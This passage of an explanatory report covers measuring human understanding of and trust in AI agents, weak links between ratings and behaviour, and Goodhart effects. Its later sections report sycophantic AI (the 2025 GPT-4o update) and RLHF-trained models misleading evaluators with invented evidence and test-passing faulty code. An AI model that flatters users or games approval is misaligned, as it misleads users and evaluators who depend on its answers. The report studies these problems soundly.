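|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 50% |
| The person who knows about the snow | 80% | 80% |

On ordinary photographs, Ruth scores higher even though she knows nothing about the program. The more accurate a machine is, the easier it is for an expert to predict its answers by doing the task in their head.

### Where prediction falls short

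Omar would pass even this test if dark fur also went with snow in the new photographs. New cases catch people who have memorised answers, but not those who have learned a surface pattern that happens to hold in every case. To catch them, a researcher has to break the pattern, for example by editing the snow out of a photograph and asking whether the label will change. Omar will say no because the fur is still dark.

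A prediction score also does not show that people can tell when a machine is wrong. Someone who cannot recognise a wolf can still learn that the program labels pictures with snow as "wolf", and will then predict its mistakes perfectly without knowing that they are mistakes.

People can also fail a prediction test despite understanding the machine very well. The programmer who wrote a chess engine may be unable to guess its next move, since anyone who could always do so would play as well as the engine. Random behaviour also limits prediction. When Schuff and colleagues added noise to their program, even a person who knew exactly how it worked couldn't have predicted every label. A lower score there is partly due to the noise, so researchers should compare it with the best score anyone could get.

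### Building a better test

Suppose a developer adds a display to the Counter Circuit kitchen that shows where the program's cook is heading, and wants to know whether the display helps people understand the program. Half the players practise with the display and half without it. Everyone then watches recordings of new games with the display switched off. Each recording pauses at certain moments so that the players can predict the program's next move.

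The group without the display is essential because people learn a lot just by watching. If players with the display predict 72% of the moves and players without it predict 70%, there is little evidence that the display helped.

The recordings should include plenty of moments when the program is about to make a mistake, such as walking past an onion it ought to use, but also moments when it is about to act correctly. COLE, one of the agents Biswas and colleagues tested, left 70% of people's openings unused in this kitchen, so a player who always predicted that it would ignore the onion would be right about 70% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the developer can pause equally often before the program uses an onion and before it ignores one, and report the two scores separately.

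After some predictions, the developer can ask whether the move was a good one, and what the program would have done if the onion had been on a different counter. The developer can easily check the second answer by moving the onion and running the program again.

The players should also play some games with the program, since the food experiments suggest that people don't always use what they could work out if asked. A player who predicts the program well from a paused recording may not think about it at all while trying to fill a pot before time runs out. The developer can test for appropriate reliance by counting how often players step in when the program is making a mistake and how often they leave it alone when it isn't.

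## Why do perception scores and behaviour so often fail to correlate?

People's opinions of a machine often bear little relation to what they do with it, whether researchers ask about trust or understanding. Psychologists get similar results when no machine is involved. Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report that the average correlation between questionnaires and behavioural tasks meant to measure the same trait is between 0 and 0.20. Their examples are self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity.

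A null correlation is one that a study could not distinguish from zero, but the true correlation may not be near zero. Suppose 31 people each play one game with a new agent in the Counter Circuit kitchen, then rate how cooperative it was. The researcher counts the hand-overs that ended in a served soup and finds that the counts and ratings correlate at 0. People may be unable to recognise cooperation, but several other things can produce the same result, sometimes in combination, and the researcher can check for most of them.

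### Noise

Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, gave psychologists a way to calculate how much random error weakens a correlation. It treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error. A correlation is the covariance of two scores (the average product of their distances from their means) divided by their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances):

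r = covariance / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

Random errors don't change the covariance on average, because an error that raises one score is as likely to occur alongside a high value of the other score as a low one. But they do spread the scores out, so the bottom of the fraction grows and the correlation shrinks. Reliability is the true scores' share of the variance, so the standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the observed scores. Substituting this for both scores gives:

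r observed = r true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation between cooperation ratings and hand-overs is 0.50. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, but the count from a single game, with all its collisions and lucky timing, has a reliability of only 0.40. The researcher should then expect to observe:

0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

Spearman (1910) thought an uncorrected correlation had little scientific value if it depended as much on how well someone had measured two things as on the things themselves. He reported that his formula for correcting correlations had met with much opposition.

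Recording more games per person helps. The formula that links alpha to the number of questions also applies to repeated games, so the average of four games would have a reliability of about 0.73, and the expected correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. If the researcher adds games and the correlation grows roughly as predicted, noise was a large part of the problem. Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that the observed correlation stays too low however many observations there are.

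A researcher who knows the reliabilities can also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation of 0.30 by 0.60 to get the true 0.50. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on the cautions that such corrected values don't improve the measures or their power to predict anything, and that researchers shouldn't use them for significance tests. They can, however, help to show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two scores are unrelated.

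Measurement noise is not always a plausible explanation for a weak correlation. Schuff and colleagues' predictability scale had an internal consistency of 0.96 but correlated at only 0.05 with correct predictions. For noise alone to shrink a true correlation of 0.50 that far, their prediction test would need a reliability of about 0.01, meaning its scores were almost entirely noise. Even if the observed correlation were 0.19, the top of its 95% confidence interval, the test's reliability would have to be only about 0.15.

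In the kitchen example, noise lowers the expected correlation to 0.30, not to 0. The rest of the gap could be chance.

### Too few people

With 31 people, an observed correlation of 0 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to +0.35. The ratings could therefore be a moderately useful guide to hand-overs, or could even be negatively correlated with them. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study of this size has only about a 37% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

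| People in the study | 95% interval around an observed 0 | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | −0.48 to +0.48 | 21% |
| 31 | −0.35 to +0.35 | 37% |
| 100 | −0.20 to +0.20 | 86% |
| 200 | −0.14 to +0.14 | 99% |

The margin on either side is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many people.

Measurement noise weakens correlations, and small samples make weak correlations harder to detect. If cooperation ratings and hand-overs had a correlation of 0.50 when measured without error, about 83% of studies with 31 people would find a significant correlation. With enough noise to lower the correlation to 0.30, that share would fall to 37%.

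Small studies also exaggerate the relationships they find. With 31 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.30, any study of that size that detects it will overstate it. A reader of ten such studies will probably see six or seven non-significant correlations and three or four that are too high, and may conclude that the relationship exists only in certain settings.

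Confidence intervals are the best protection against this mistake because they show whether a null correlation rules out a useful relationship. The null result from Schuff and colleagues' 200 people very nearly did, while the one from the 17 Army aviators ruled out hardly anything.

### Too little difference between people

A measure can work well in experiments and still be useless for comparing people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, trace this to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable when nearly everyone shows it, whereas researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable when it ranks people consistently. A measure can't do that if everyone responds in much the same way.

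In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in green than when it is printed in red. In one large project, every attempt to replicate this effect succeeded. Hedge and colleagues had students do the Stroop task and six other well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart, to see whether the same people showed the largest effects each time.

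The reliability of the Stroop slowdown was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it. The reliability of that slowdown was 0.40 and 0.57, even though the typical error in a person's score was only 15 milliseconds, because the students differed from one another by little more than that. A questionnaire about impulsiveness, which psychologists had designed to distinguish between people, had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.91 in the same students.

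The paradox could arise when a developer makes a decision aid more accurate and measures how much more often each of 30 people follows it. In the first column, for example, the reliability is 5² / (5² + 10²), or 0.20.

| | People respond alike | People respond differently |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in advice followed | 20 points | 20 points |
| Standard deviation of true differences between people | 5 points | 20 points |
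| Standard deviation of random error | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average rise divided by its standard error | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Reliability of each person's rise | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Highest correlation to expect with any other score | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The experiment is twice as convincing when people respond alike, but we can then learn very little about each person from their individual rise. Even a flawless trust questionnaire couldn't be expected to correlate above 0.45 with these individual rises. A developer would usually be pleased with an improvement that helps everybody equally, and it would be odd to treat the resulting null correlation as a fault in the questionnaire.

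The rise in this example is a difference between two scores, and such scores are especially prone to this problem. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of traits that influence both equally, such as quick reactions, but leaves the random error from each. In one of Hedge and colleagues' groups, reaction times with matching and conflicting arrows had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. Intentional binding, the indirect measure of feeling in control, is also a difference score, which may be one reason it correlates weakly with ratings.

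Dang and colleagues say that researchers can make some of these tasks much more reliable with more trials and better statistical models, but rarely do. Haaf, in *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox*, observes that the usual remedies assume people's scores are just too noisy to reveal their abilities. When people barely differ, removing enough noise takes many more trials. The developer would need 16 times as many to raise the reliability in the first column from 0.20 to 0.80.

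Plotting the scores is an easy first check. If 25 of the 31 teams in the kitchen had one or two successful hand-overs, there is hardly any variation for the ratings to correlate with. The researcher could then recruit a wider range of players or let the agent's behaviour vary more. Widening the range can strengthen a correlation, as the random agent did in Siu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment, but the result applies only to that wider range.

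### Changes within people and differences between them

Sometimes both scores are accurate but the researcher has correlated them at the wrong level. The next table gives invented data for four warehouse workers who use a sorting aid for three weeks while its developer improves it. Each week the workers rate their trust in the aid from 1 to 7, and the software records how often they follow its advice.

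| Worker | Trust in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Advice followed in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Average trust | Average advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2, 3, 4 | 30%, 40%, 50% | 3 | 40% |
| Eli | 2, 3, 4 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 3 | 70% |
| Farah | 5, 6, 7 | 30%, 40%, 50% | 6 | 40% |
| Gus | 5, 6, 7 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 6 | 70% |

Each worker's trust and use rise together, with a correlation of +1. Across the four workers' averages, the correlation is 0. Eli follows the aid often because he has a heavy workload, and Farah follows it less because she is very good at sorting by hand. Pooling all 12 weekly readings gives a correlation of 0.23, which describes neither the differences between workers nor the changes within each worker.

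Dang and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their snacks and did a task that required them to press a key for most signals but hold back for one. Changes in a person's performance from one moment to another predicted how much they snacked over the next hour. But people who were better at the task overall did not snack less than others.

Trust in automation may follow the same pattern, which would fit the two reviews by Patton and Wickens.

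Experiments can also reveal a connection that correlations across people miss. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of −0.06 between the Stroop task and a task in which people must cancel a key press when they hear a tone. Correcting for unreliability gave only −0.11. Yet they cite an experiment that combined the two tasks, in which people took longer to cancel a key press when the word and its colour conflicted. This suggests that the two tasks share some mental processes, even though a person's performance on one does little to predict their performance on the other.

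To separate the levels, a researcher has to measure the same people several times and correlate the scores within each person. Even then, trust and use might both rise over three weeks just because the workers are getting used to the job. The developer could rule this out by improving the aid in some weeks and making it worse in others, in random order.

An employer who wants to use a trust questionnaire to choose operators needs the correlation between people instead.

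### General attitudes and single acts

Social psychologists argued about attitudes and behaviour for decades before anyone asked about trust in AI. In 1934, Richard LaPiere described travelling around the United States with a young Chinese couple, whom almost every hotel and restaurant received courteously. When he later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, nearly all who replied said no. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) review this history in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* and note the obvious weakness that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple.

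In 1937, Stephen Corey compared students' attitudes to cheating with how much they cheated when marking their own tests. According to Armitage and Christian, the correlation was 0.02, even though Corey had used an established and reliable attitude scale. By 1969, Allan Wicker had reviewed dozens of studies and concluded that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He doubted that stable attitudes existed.

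Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, offered a less drastic explanation. Any behaviour involves an action, a target, a context and a time, and a question about an attitude can specify all four or leave them open. In their review, they found strong correlations only when the attitude and the behaviour matched closely on at least the target and the action. Someone's opinion of religion is a poor guide to whether they will go to church this Sunday, because the weather, the distance and their family's plans matter too.

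Attitudes to a specific behaviour can predict it much better than general attitudes do. Ajzen and colleagues compare two studies. In one, general attitudes to the church had a median correlation of 0.19 with acts such as attending services and donating money. In the other, attitudes to using birth control had a median correlation of 0.68 with whether people used it.

Trust questionnaires often have the same mismatch. The item "I generally trust automation" doesn't specify the machine, the job or the stakes, so it would be surprising if it predicted whether an aviator hands over one particular task during a five-minute trial. Trust and behaviour were much more closely linked among Pharmer and colleagues' students, who rated their trust in the same advice they had been following or rejecting. The mismatch can't be the only explanation, though, because the checklist that the aviators filled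 in after each trial didn't predict their behaviour either.

The researcher can instead keep the general question and measure a wider range of behaviour. In a 1974 study by Fishbein and Ajzen, general attitudes to religion were mostly poor predictors of any one of 100 religious behaviours, but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with the total across all of them. Two equally devout people may express their devotion differently, one by giving money and the other by organising the church picnic, and a total counts both.

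Some arithmetic shows why adding up weak relationships works so well. Suppose an attitude correlates at 0.15 with each act, and any two acts correlate at 0.05 with each other. For k acts, the correlation between the attitude and the total is:

r = k × 0.15 / √(k + k × (k − 1) × 0.05)

This gives 0.39 for 10 acts and 0.61 for 100. The accidents that affect a single act mostly cancel out in the total.

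Ajzen and colleagues therefore reject the idea that attitudes have little to do with behaviour. They attribute most of the early null results to comparing a broad attitude with a single, rather arbitrary act. This seriously challenges anyone who cites a low correlation between trust and reliance as evidence that trust questionnaires don't work. A researcher could test their explanation by combining several measures of reliance across several tasks, such as how often people follow the machine's advice, how long they leave it running and how rarely they check it.

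The figure for 100 behaviours is probably inflated, because the participants reported their own behaviour. Someone who wants to appear religious can exaggerate both their attitude and their churchgoing. But combining behaviours also raises the correlation when researchers record what people do. In a study of a proposed university exam, students' attitudes correlated at 0.34 to 0.43 with each of three actions, such as signing a petition against it, and at 0.60 with the three combined. Among the students the exam would affect most, the combined correlation was 0.82.

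How well ratings predict behaviour also depends on experience. Ajzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated how interesting they found several kinds of puzzle, then had 15 minutes to play with them. The ratings correlated with people's choices at about 0.5 if they had already tried the puzzles, and at about 0.2 if they had only seen descriptions and solved examples. Trust ratings from people who have only read about a machine may be similarly weak predictors of behaviour.

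Neither remedy works for every purpose. A hospital can't tell from a total over 100 acts whether a nurse will override the pump this afternoon. A perfectly matched question, such as "Will you follow the pump's next recommendation?", may predict the act very well but reveal little about trust. A nurse might say yes because she is too busy to do anything else.

### Two constructs with one name

Questionnaires and behavioural measures may also fail to correlate because they measure different things. Dang and colleagues point out that some behavioural tasks are reliable but still hardly correlate with questionnaires, and that correcting for noise does not always raise the correlation. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that two measures with the same name must measure the same construct.

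Questionnaires usually ask what people are like in everyday life, while behavioural tasks measure their best performance in one unusual situation. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which traits such as narcissism and psychopathy were unrelated to performance on a highly reliable test of empathy but strongly related to how empathetic people said they were. The researchers' explanation is that people with these traits can empathise but generally don't.

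This difference between ability and habit also applies to understanding a machine. Players who can predict the program from a paused recording may not try to during a game. A player who says "I don't really follow what it's doing" could therefore be describing the game accurately and still score well on the recordings. To check this, the researcher could compare the ratings with what players do unprompted, such as whether they clear the way before the program arrives.

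Economists have questioned, for similar reasons, a measure of trust that much of their research relies on. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) put this and many other questions to Harvard students. Three to four weeks later, 196 students played a game in pairs for real money.

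In an experiment by Glaeser and colleagues, a sender received $15 and could pass any part of it to a recipient. The experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed on, and the recipient could return any amount. The experimenters treated the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than those who had not, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But among recipients, an index of three such questions correlated at 0.34 with how much they gave back. The survey appeared to measure how trustworthy people were rather than how much they trusted others. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people asked about others may think of themselves first, so honest people conclude that most people are honest.

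This result does not rule out the other explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the 22-cent difference runs from about −$1.80 to +$2.20, so the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. There was also little variation to predict, because 71% of senders passed on the full $15. And the standard question is very general. Only two of the survey's 12 attitude measures predicted the amount sent. Both were specifically about strangers, and they predicted it only when the two players were strangers. Two successes out of 12 could be luck, but Ajzen and Fishbein would expect this pattern.

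Questions about past behaviour predicted the amount students sent somewhat better than the standard questions about attitudes did. An index of how often students lent money or belongings, or left their door unlocked, correlated at 0.22 with the amount they sent.

Researchers can also be too quick to conclude from a low correlation that two measures capture different constructs. The implicit association test is meant to detect racial bias through a behavioural task instead of direct questions. Its scores barely correlate with the attitudes people state, and some psychologists took this as evidence that it measures unconscious bias. Dang and colleagues cite newer analyses suggesting that the test mostly fails to pick up differences between people, so the low correlation may come from a poor measure rather than a separate construct.

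There would be better evidence that perception scores and behaviour reflect two different constructs if both measures were reliable, matched in content and collected from many people, yet still hardly correlated and each predicted something different. Few studies of people and machines come close to meeting these conditions.

### Which measure is at fault?

When a perception score and a behavioural measure don't correlate, the result can't show which of the two failed. Researchers tend to blame the questionnaire, reasonably enough, because people flatter themselves and forget things. Love and colleagues concentrate on behaviour for the more practical reason that a radiographer's diagnosis affects the patient far more than the radiographer's opinion of the software does. That is a good reason to record diagnoses, but it doesn't make a diagnosis a measure of trust.

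Behavioural measures often don't agree with one another either. *Do behavioral measures of self-control assess construct-level variance* (2020) reports that most of the correlations it examined were small and not significant. Besides the survey and the money game, Glaeser and colleagues measured trust by asking students how much they would value having an envelope containing $10, addressed to them, dropped in a public place. Students who trusted strangers to send it on should have valued this more. This measure and the money game correlated at only 0.16, so a questionnaire that correlated perfectly with one would have correlated at only 0.16 with the other.

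For some constructs, the questionnaire may even be the better measure. *Diverging results with converging operations* suggests that people's reports should define impulsivity when reports and tasks disagree. Similarly, if researchers want to know whether someone feels in control of a machine, it is hard to see why they should trust a reaction time over that person's answer.

Behaviour can also have causes that the researcher didn't consider. In *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Karlan (2005) used a trust game with borrowers from FINCA, an organisation that makes small loans. People who returned more money in the game were more likely to repay their loans a year later, so this was a good measure of trustworthiness. But people who sent more money, which was meant to show trust, saved less and had more trouble repaying. Karlan wondered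 whether they were trusting or just liked to gamble.

The standard survey questions predicted people's financial decisions in Karlan's study. A researcher who had only the game and the survey might well have discarded the survey because the two disagreed.

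## What happens when a measure of cooperation becomes a target?

In Karlan's study, borrowers who returned more money in the trust game were more likely to repay their loans. Suppose the lender had then announced that only people who returned at least half the money could borrow. Borrowers would have returned half whether or not they meant to repay, and the game would have become a much worse guide to who was trustworthy.

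The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He argued that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Donald Campbell, the psychologist who devised the traits-by-methods table with Fiske, similarly argued that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it and distort whatever it monitors. The most popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

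In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out that people use these laws to describe several different problems, and they distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect.

| Kind | Why the link weakens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scorers are partly just lucky | A developer keeps the agents with the most hand-overs, including some that had a lucky game |
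| Extremal | Extreme scores lie where the old relationship no longer holds | A robot cuts its idle time until it crowds its partner |
| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing what it used to reflect | A developer adds friendly wording, which raises ratings and changes nothing else |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the measure | An agent learns to win approval instead of helping |

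### Choosing the top scorers

Suppose a developer tests many agents and keeps the 5% whose teams earn the most points, hoping they are also the most cooperative. How well this works depends on the correlation between points and cooperation, written ρ. If the two are jointly normal (roughly, each follows a bell curve, and they are related by a straight line with the same scatter everywhere), an agent that is m standard deviations above average on points will be, on average, ρ × m standard deviations above average on cooperation.

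The top 5% of a bell curve starts about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the cases in it average 2.06. So for the agents the developer keeps:

average cooperation = ρ × 2.06

When Biswas and colleagues had people play with their agents, the correlation between points and constructive interdependence was 0.19 in the Counter Circuit kitchen and 0.81 in Forced Coordination. The count of constructive interdependence stands in for cooperation itself in the next table, where all averages are in standard deviations above the mean.

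| Agents the developer keeps | Average on points | Average on cooperation if ρ = 0.19 | Average on cooperation if ρ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.39 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.64 | 2.73 |

When the correlation is 0.81, over 99% of the agents in the top 5% are more cooperative than average. When it is 0.19, only about 65% are, and 50% would be if the developer picked agents at random.

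Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable because any inexact measure has it. But it is the mildest of the four. The chosen agents are still better than average, and stricter selection picks even better ones, though with a correlation of 0.19 the improvement is slow.

The developer may be disappointed when the chosen agents play again. If a hand-over count from a single game has a reliability of 0.40, two counts from the same agent will correlate at about 0.40. Agents in the top 5% will therefore average only about 0.83 standard deviations above the mean in their next game. Their scores drop because they were partly lucky the first time, not because they have got worse.

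Real scores often break the assumption of joint normality. Most teams in Counter Circuit had only one or two constructive interdependences, so their scores did not follow a bell curve. A few extreme scores cause a bigger problem. If 999 agents average five hand-overs each and one more agent passes the same onion back and forth 60 times, the count might track cooperation very well across the 999. But a developer who keeps only the top-scoring agent will get the one that never helps.

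### Beyond the data, and behind the score

The calculation also assumes that the straight line continues as far as the developer pushes. Suppose the quality of a robot's teamwork depends on the percentage of time it stands idle:

quality = 10 − (idle time − 15)² / 100

The developer doesn't know this formula and has only seen robots that idle 40%, 30% or 20% of the time. These robots have quality scores of 3.75, 7.75 and 9.75, so less idling looks better. A straight line fitted to these three points predicts a score of about 16 for a robot that never stops. Its true score is 7.75, the same as that of a robot that idles 30% of the time, because a robot that always has to be moving gets in its partner's way.

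In this example, one formula holds throughout, and the developer mistook a curve for a line. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, the person might tolerate a busy robot up to a certain speed, then step back and let it do everything. Even a careful fit to the earlier data would not have predicted that change.

In the earlier cases, the developer only chose among robots or pushed them further in one direction. Causal effects arise when the developer changes something that the score depends on. Suppose people tend to give higher ratings to kitchen agents that cooperate more. A developer reads this and makes an agent say "Great idea!" whenever the person picks up an onion. Ratings rise by half a point, but the agent still ignores every onion the person puts down. The original correlation was real, but the developer raised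 the ratings directly, without changing the cooperative behaviour that used to produce them.

A change that helps everyone can still weaken the correlation between two measures. Perhaps players with gaming experience both pass more onions and rate the agent higher, because they can follow what it is doing. If the researcher gives every player an hour of practice, both scores may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because the practice has removed many of the differences in skill that produced it. One score is then less useful as a stand-in for the other, even though the teams are better off.

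Adversarial effects need a second party. A hospital might announce that it will buy whichever scheduling assistant its nurses rate highest after a one-week trial. A vendor could then design an assistant that agrees to every request for a day off and postpones the resulting gaps in the rota until the following month. The nurses' ratings may have been a good guide to the quality of scheduling software until vendors knew that a contract depended on them.

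Nobody has to plan this. A program that learns from ratings can end up behaving in the same way because its training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. (Such a case has causal and extremal elements too. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the kinds often occur together.)

### Training on what people like

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

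OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

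Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the users' response.

OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, among other things, in such trials. The trial therefore relied partly on a measure that training had just pushed up, which made it poorly suited to revealing that the ratings had diverged from what OpenAI wanted. The testers' unease was vague, but it depended less on those ratings.

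OpenAI's account is not a controlled experiment, because the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

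*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people reward sycophancy. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people talked to an AI about a conflict from their own lives, and the AI either affirmed what they had done or didn't. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided either with them or with the readers.

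The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's answers in the live chat and in one of the imagined disputes. The quality ratings come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper.

| Effect of sycophantic replies | Live chat about a real conflict | Imagined dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher | 62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower | 28% lower |
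| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who used any of these ratings to choose between the two versions would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise. Changing the tone wouldn't help much, because there was no detectable difference between warm and neutral wording in how right people felt or how willing they were to make up.

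Nobody knows who was in the wrong in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They didn't train an AI on the ratings, so their results show which way such training would push it but not how far.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people chatted briefly with three unlabelled AI systems and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. Yet people assigned to a sycophantic AI reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people assigned to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). A developer who looked only at which system people chose would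 have missed this difference in satisfaction.

Questionnaires can still detect sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that when people rated chatbots for sycophancy itself, they scored the more sycophantic ones 2.32 standard deviations higher. People can evidently notice flattery and still like the reply. But if a developer rewarded low scores on this scale, the scale would become a new target, and a model might learn to disagree on minor points while still endorsing whatever the person had decided.

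### Did approval rise without correctness?

Showing a Goodhart effect requires comparing the proxy with the goal before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those judgements, and then train the first model to earn high scores from the reward model.

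Wen and colleagues used two tasks where they could check the answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program. They trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built for this task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests in a much longer set, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward imitated a human evaluator well, since it correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

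Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and paid them more when they judged correctly.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often evaluators approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

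Correctness barely increased in any of the three set-ups, and evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained models produced more persuasive arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. This looks like a clear Goodhart effect.

The question-answering results are much weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models never received the story, so their scores could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it. The model in training did receive the story, but the software had cut it so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

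Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the set-up with the general reward, but gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49%, roughly chance, to 72%. With the newer model but the text cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. That is partly fair, since evaluators are often short of time, but the paper doesn't mention that the reward models had no story at all. The critique by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because they did not repeat the human evaluations and re-ran only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the software cut short only about a third of the problem descriptions, so that result is less doubtful, though still far from reliable.

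Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and they distinguish two kinds of approval. Paid evaluators try to work out whether an answer is right, while users press a button according to whether they liked it. The GPT-4o update used approval from users, which is a weaker measure of correctness even before a model is trained on it.

### Training on hand-overs

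Biswas and colleagues have tried using their own measure of cooperation as a training target. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP, three of the agents from their main study, with this reward:

training reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependences

Over five million time steps, the number of constructive interdependences rose for all three, but it hardly changed when the agents trained on task reward alone. Task reward was about the same in both cases.

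The count includes only constructive interdependences, which rules out the most obvious way to inflate it, passing things around pointlessly. When HSP played Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, the pair averaged 1.82 constructive interdependences and 12.32 non-constructive ones. COLE's pair averaged 10.23 constructive and 6.58 non-constructive. Counting both kinds would have given totals of about 14 and 17, making the two pairs look almost equally cooperative.

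Another loophole remains, because an agent gets the same bonus for handing over an onion even when it could have carried the onion to the pot faster itself. But the bonus is small: if each hand-over counts as one and a soup is worth the usual 20 points, passing all three onions and the dish adds only 1.2 points. An agent that missed a soup because it spent too long passing would lose far more than it gained, which may be why task reward held up.

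Biswas and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to cooperate without doing worse at the task. Their evidence is a set of training curves, from training in which the agents' partners were other programs. They report no games between people and the retrained agents, so nobody yet knows whether people would cooperate better with them. An agent may have learned to leave onions where its artificial partners usually look, which won't help a person who looks somewhere else.

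The obvious next step is to have people play with both versions of each agent without knowing which is which. A higher count of constructive interdependences would be weaker evidence of cooperation than it was in the original study, because the retrained agents were rewarded for raising it. The evidence would be stronger if they also did better on something their training never rewarded, such as changing course when the person does.

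### Why proxies fail, and why they sometimes don't

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to get rid of the city's rats by paying for dead ones. When the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying for tails. Soon people saw tailless rats running around the city, and some residents bred rats for the reward. After the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

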